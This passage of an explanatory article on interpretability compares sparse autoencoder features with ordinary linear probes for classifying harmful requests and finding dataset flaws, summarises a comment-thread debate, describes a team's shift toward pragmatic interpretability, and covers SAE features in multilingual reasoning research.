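In Smith and colleagues' data, only the harmless requests included questions, so one of the features that best separated them from harmful requests responded to question marks. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. The linear probe might otherwise have relied on these differences, so removing them helped it too, and the comparison somewhat understates how useful the SAE was.

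Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar flaws in datasets. In one dataset, text written by an AI system ended in a full stop more often than human text did. But they could also find this flaw by running an ordinary probe on a large collection of text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, still considered SAEs considerably easier to use for this, because tools for browsing their features already exist. They also expected the ordinary probe to miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data, though they didn't test this.

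A commenter on their post argued that even a perfect SAE might lose these comparisons. All the probes used the same layer, where the model might not represent the concept directly. The concept might also consist of many smaller ones, more than a sparse probe can include. In either case, an ordinary probe can combine hundreds of weak clues. Someone replied, agreeing that the results matter little to people who want SAEs only for discovering features, but added that SAEs are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts and not the ones people need to detect.

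Smith and colleagues reached a similar position. They gave less priority to research on improving SAEs but kept them as a tool for investigating unexplained behaviour. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, later described a wider change in the same team, from trying to understand models completely to doing work that can be tested on concrete tasks.

*What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) shows how an SAE feature can suggest a useful hypothesis even if it misses too many cases to be a reliable classifier. The researchers trained SAEs on numerical summaries of passages from models' written reasoning. For each feature, GPT-4o compared ten passages that activated it strongly with ten that didn't and described the difference. The researchers then measured whether answers were more accurate when the feature was present. A difference in accuracy doesn't show that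 the feature caused it. To test that, they would need to change the reasoning itself and check whether the answers improve.
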